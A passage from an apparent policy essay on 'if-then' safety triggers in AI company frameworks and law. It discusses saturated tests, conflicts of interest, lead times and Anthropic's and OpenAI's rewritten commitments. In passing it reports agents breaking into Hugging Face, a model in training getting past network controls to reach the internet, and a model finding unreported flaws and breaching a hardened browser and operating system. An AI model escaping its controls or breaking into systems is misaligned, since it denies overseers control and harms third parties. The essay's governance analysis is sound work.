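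The trigger also wasn't the only cause of the restraint. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. An accident with other models therefore led to some of the precautions that a trigger rule is meant to prompt before anything goes wrong.

### When tests stop giving an answer

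Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known vulnerabilities. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

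OpenAI could settle the question in less than a month because a working attack proves that a model can produce one. Biology has no equally quick and safe proof. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could provide stronger evidence, but by the time one ends, stronger models are available. Anthropic had turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

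If tests can't rule out a danger in this year's model, they probably won't be able to rule it out in next year's either. A rule that takes effect when a danger can't be ruled out would then apply to every later model, like an ordinary permanent rule. That may be acceptable for monitoring, but a pause triggered the same way might never end.

A legislature can reduce the problem by funding new tests before models reach the top score on the old ones, and by stating in the rule what happens when they do. A review clause helps if it lets officials replace the test. Incident reports can help too, because they show what people have done with a model, whatever its score.

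### A judge with an interest in the result

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. They all work for the company or sit on its board. Anthropic's older policy had a similar weakness. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that the company changed the policy partly because it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold. Reaching one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

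OpenAI declared Astra Critical anyway, which counts in its favour. But by then OpenAI could make the declaration and still release the model two days later, and customers also learned from it that the model was unusually powerful. The declaration would be stronger evidence of honesty if it had led to a year's delay. Self-judged triggers are awkward because the more they require of a company, the more it gains by finding that its model hasn't met them.

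The company's later acts of restraint have involved larger sacrifices. On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI lost sales and research time through these decisions, but they were voluntary and it could reverse them.

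Giving the decision to someone outside the company reduces the conflict of interest, but may introduce another. The NSA, for example, knows a lot about hacking but also uses hacking tools itself. Auditors paid by developers have a reason to keep them happy. Whistleblower protection is useful no matter who decides, because it lets an employee who thinks the finding is wrong tell a regulator.

### Triggers that leave too little time

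OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026. Astra reached Critical about seven months later. Judging by how long the three state laws took, a legislature that started work on a frontier law in response to the first event would still have been working on it when the second occurred.

The size of the buffer should therefore depend on how long the response takes. Suppose a dangerous capability corresponds to 40-hour tasks, the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, and the response takes a year. The trigger then has to come three doublings earlier, when models can do tasks of only 5 hours. Many people would call that premature. Even three doublings may be too few if a model jumps above the trend, as Mythos did in hacking.

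A rule that depends on a capability appearing could have two triggers. The early one would require only preparation, such as better security and trained evaluators, and the later one would put the restrictions into effect. Critics would have less reason to object to the early trigger, because a false alarm would do little harm.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, but for hacking it didn't fully specify how the company should respond at the Critical level. The April 2025 version requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical standard". When Astra approached that level 16 months later, OpenAI paused some of the work on it and continued the rest under stricter controls. On 18 August many tasks were still on hold while engineers rebuilt the systems they ran on, and the company's largest planned training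 run did not restart until 28 August. Whether this satisfied the requirement to halt depends on whether the new controls met the Critical standard, which the framework hadn't defined.

Anthropic had likewise left its highest safety levels mostly undefined, because it expected to understand them better as it got closer to them. That is reasonable for a company still learning what works. However, a trigger with no prepared response doesn't shorten the lead time by much, because people still have to start preparing one when the trigger is reached.

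### Commitments rewritten near the threshold

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. It committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 guide to if-then commitments and later went to work on Anthropic's policy, led the rewrite.

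Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped and others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead. It also considered some of its future commitments impossible to keep on its own. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable foreign intelligence services was "currently not possible". Anthropic decided to restructure the policy before it reached the levels that would have required such protection.

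The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public list of non-binding goals, along with a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models only the company's staff can use. Anthropic's version history shows three later versions by the end of May.

The pause had always been conditional. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the old policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But they say many people read the promise as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer put any value on such promises from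 AI companies.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Both judgements can be right, because the new policy describes more accurately what Anthropic will do and is therefore less useful to anyone who was relying on the old one.

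A list of dangers can quickly become outdated. The February version of Anthropic's policy removed references to hacking, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos and held it back because of its hacking abilities. This was the company's most conspicuous act of restraint that year.

OpenAI has made similar changes. In April 2025 it added a clause under which it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Safety experts disagreed about the clause, Fortune (2025) reported. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging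 Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the first warning about Astra, and OpenAI had not announced that it had finished when the September designation came.

These rules will need some revision. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued that companies should publish imperfect risk policies early and improve them as they learn. But a company learns most when it has a powerful new model, which is also when it has the most to gain from a weaker rule. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether a change improves the rule or weakens it.

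A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that companies act as if they had made their commitments years ago. Its example is a promise made in 2020 to pause if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned. Models have since met that condition or come close, so on this view developers should already have stopped. The post is a good reminder that people get used to warning signs. But someone writing in 2020 couldn't have known how mild the first examples would be, and a trigger that nobody can revise couldn't be adjusted to account for that.

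The companies' record is strong evidence against relying on voluntary triggers, which Karnofsky himself had warned against in 2024, but weaker evidence against putting triggers into law. A law that binds every developer in a country removes much of Anthropic's argument about competition, though not the part about foreign rivals. Anthropic asked for such rules, including a government power to block dangerous releases, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026.

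Legislators rewrite rules near the deadline too. The EU postponed its high-risk duties at the last minute because technical standards were missing, but it did so by public vote, and anyone could check the reason. California's SB 53 takes an intermediate approach. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, but may change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A stricter law could require notice before the change and keep the old commitments in force for any model the developer has already begun to train.
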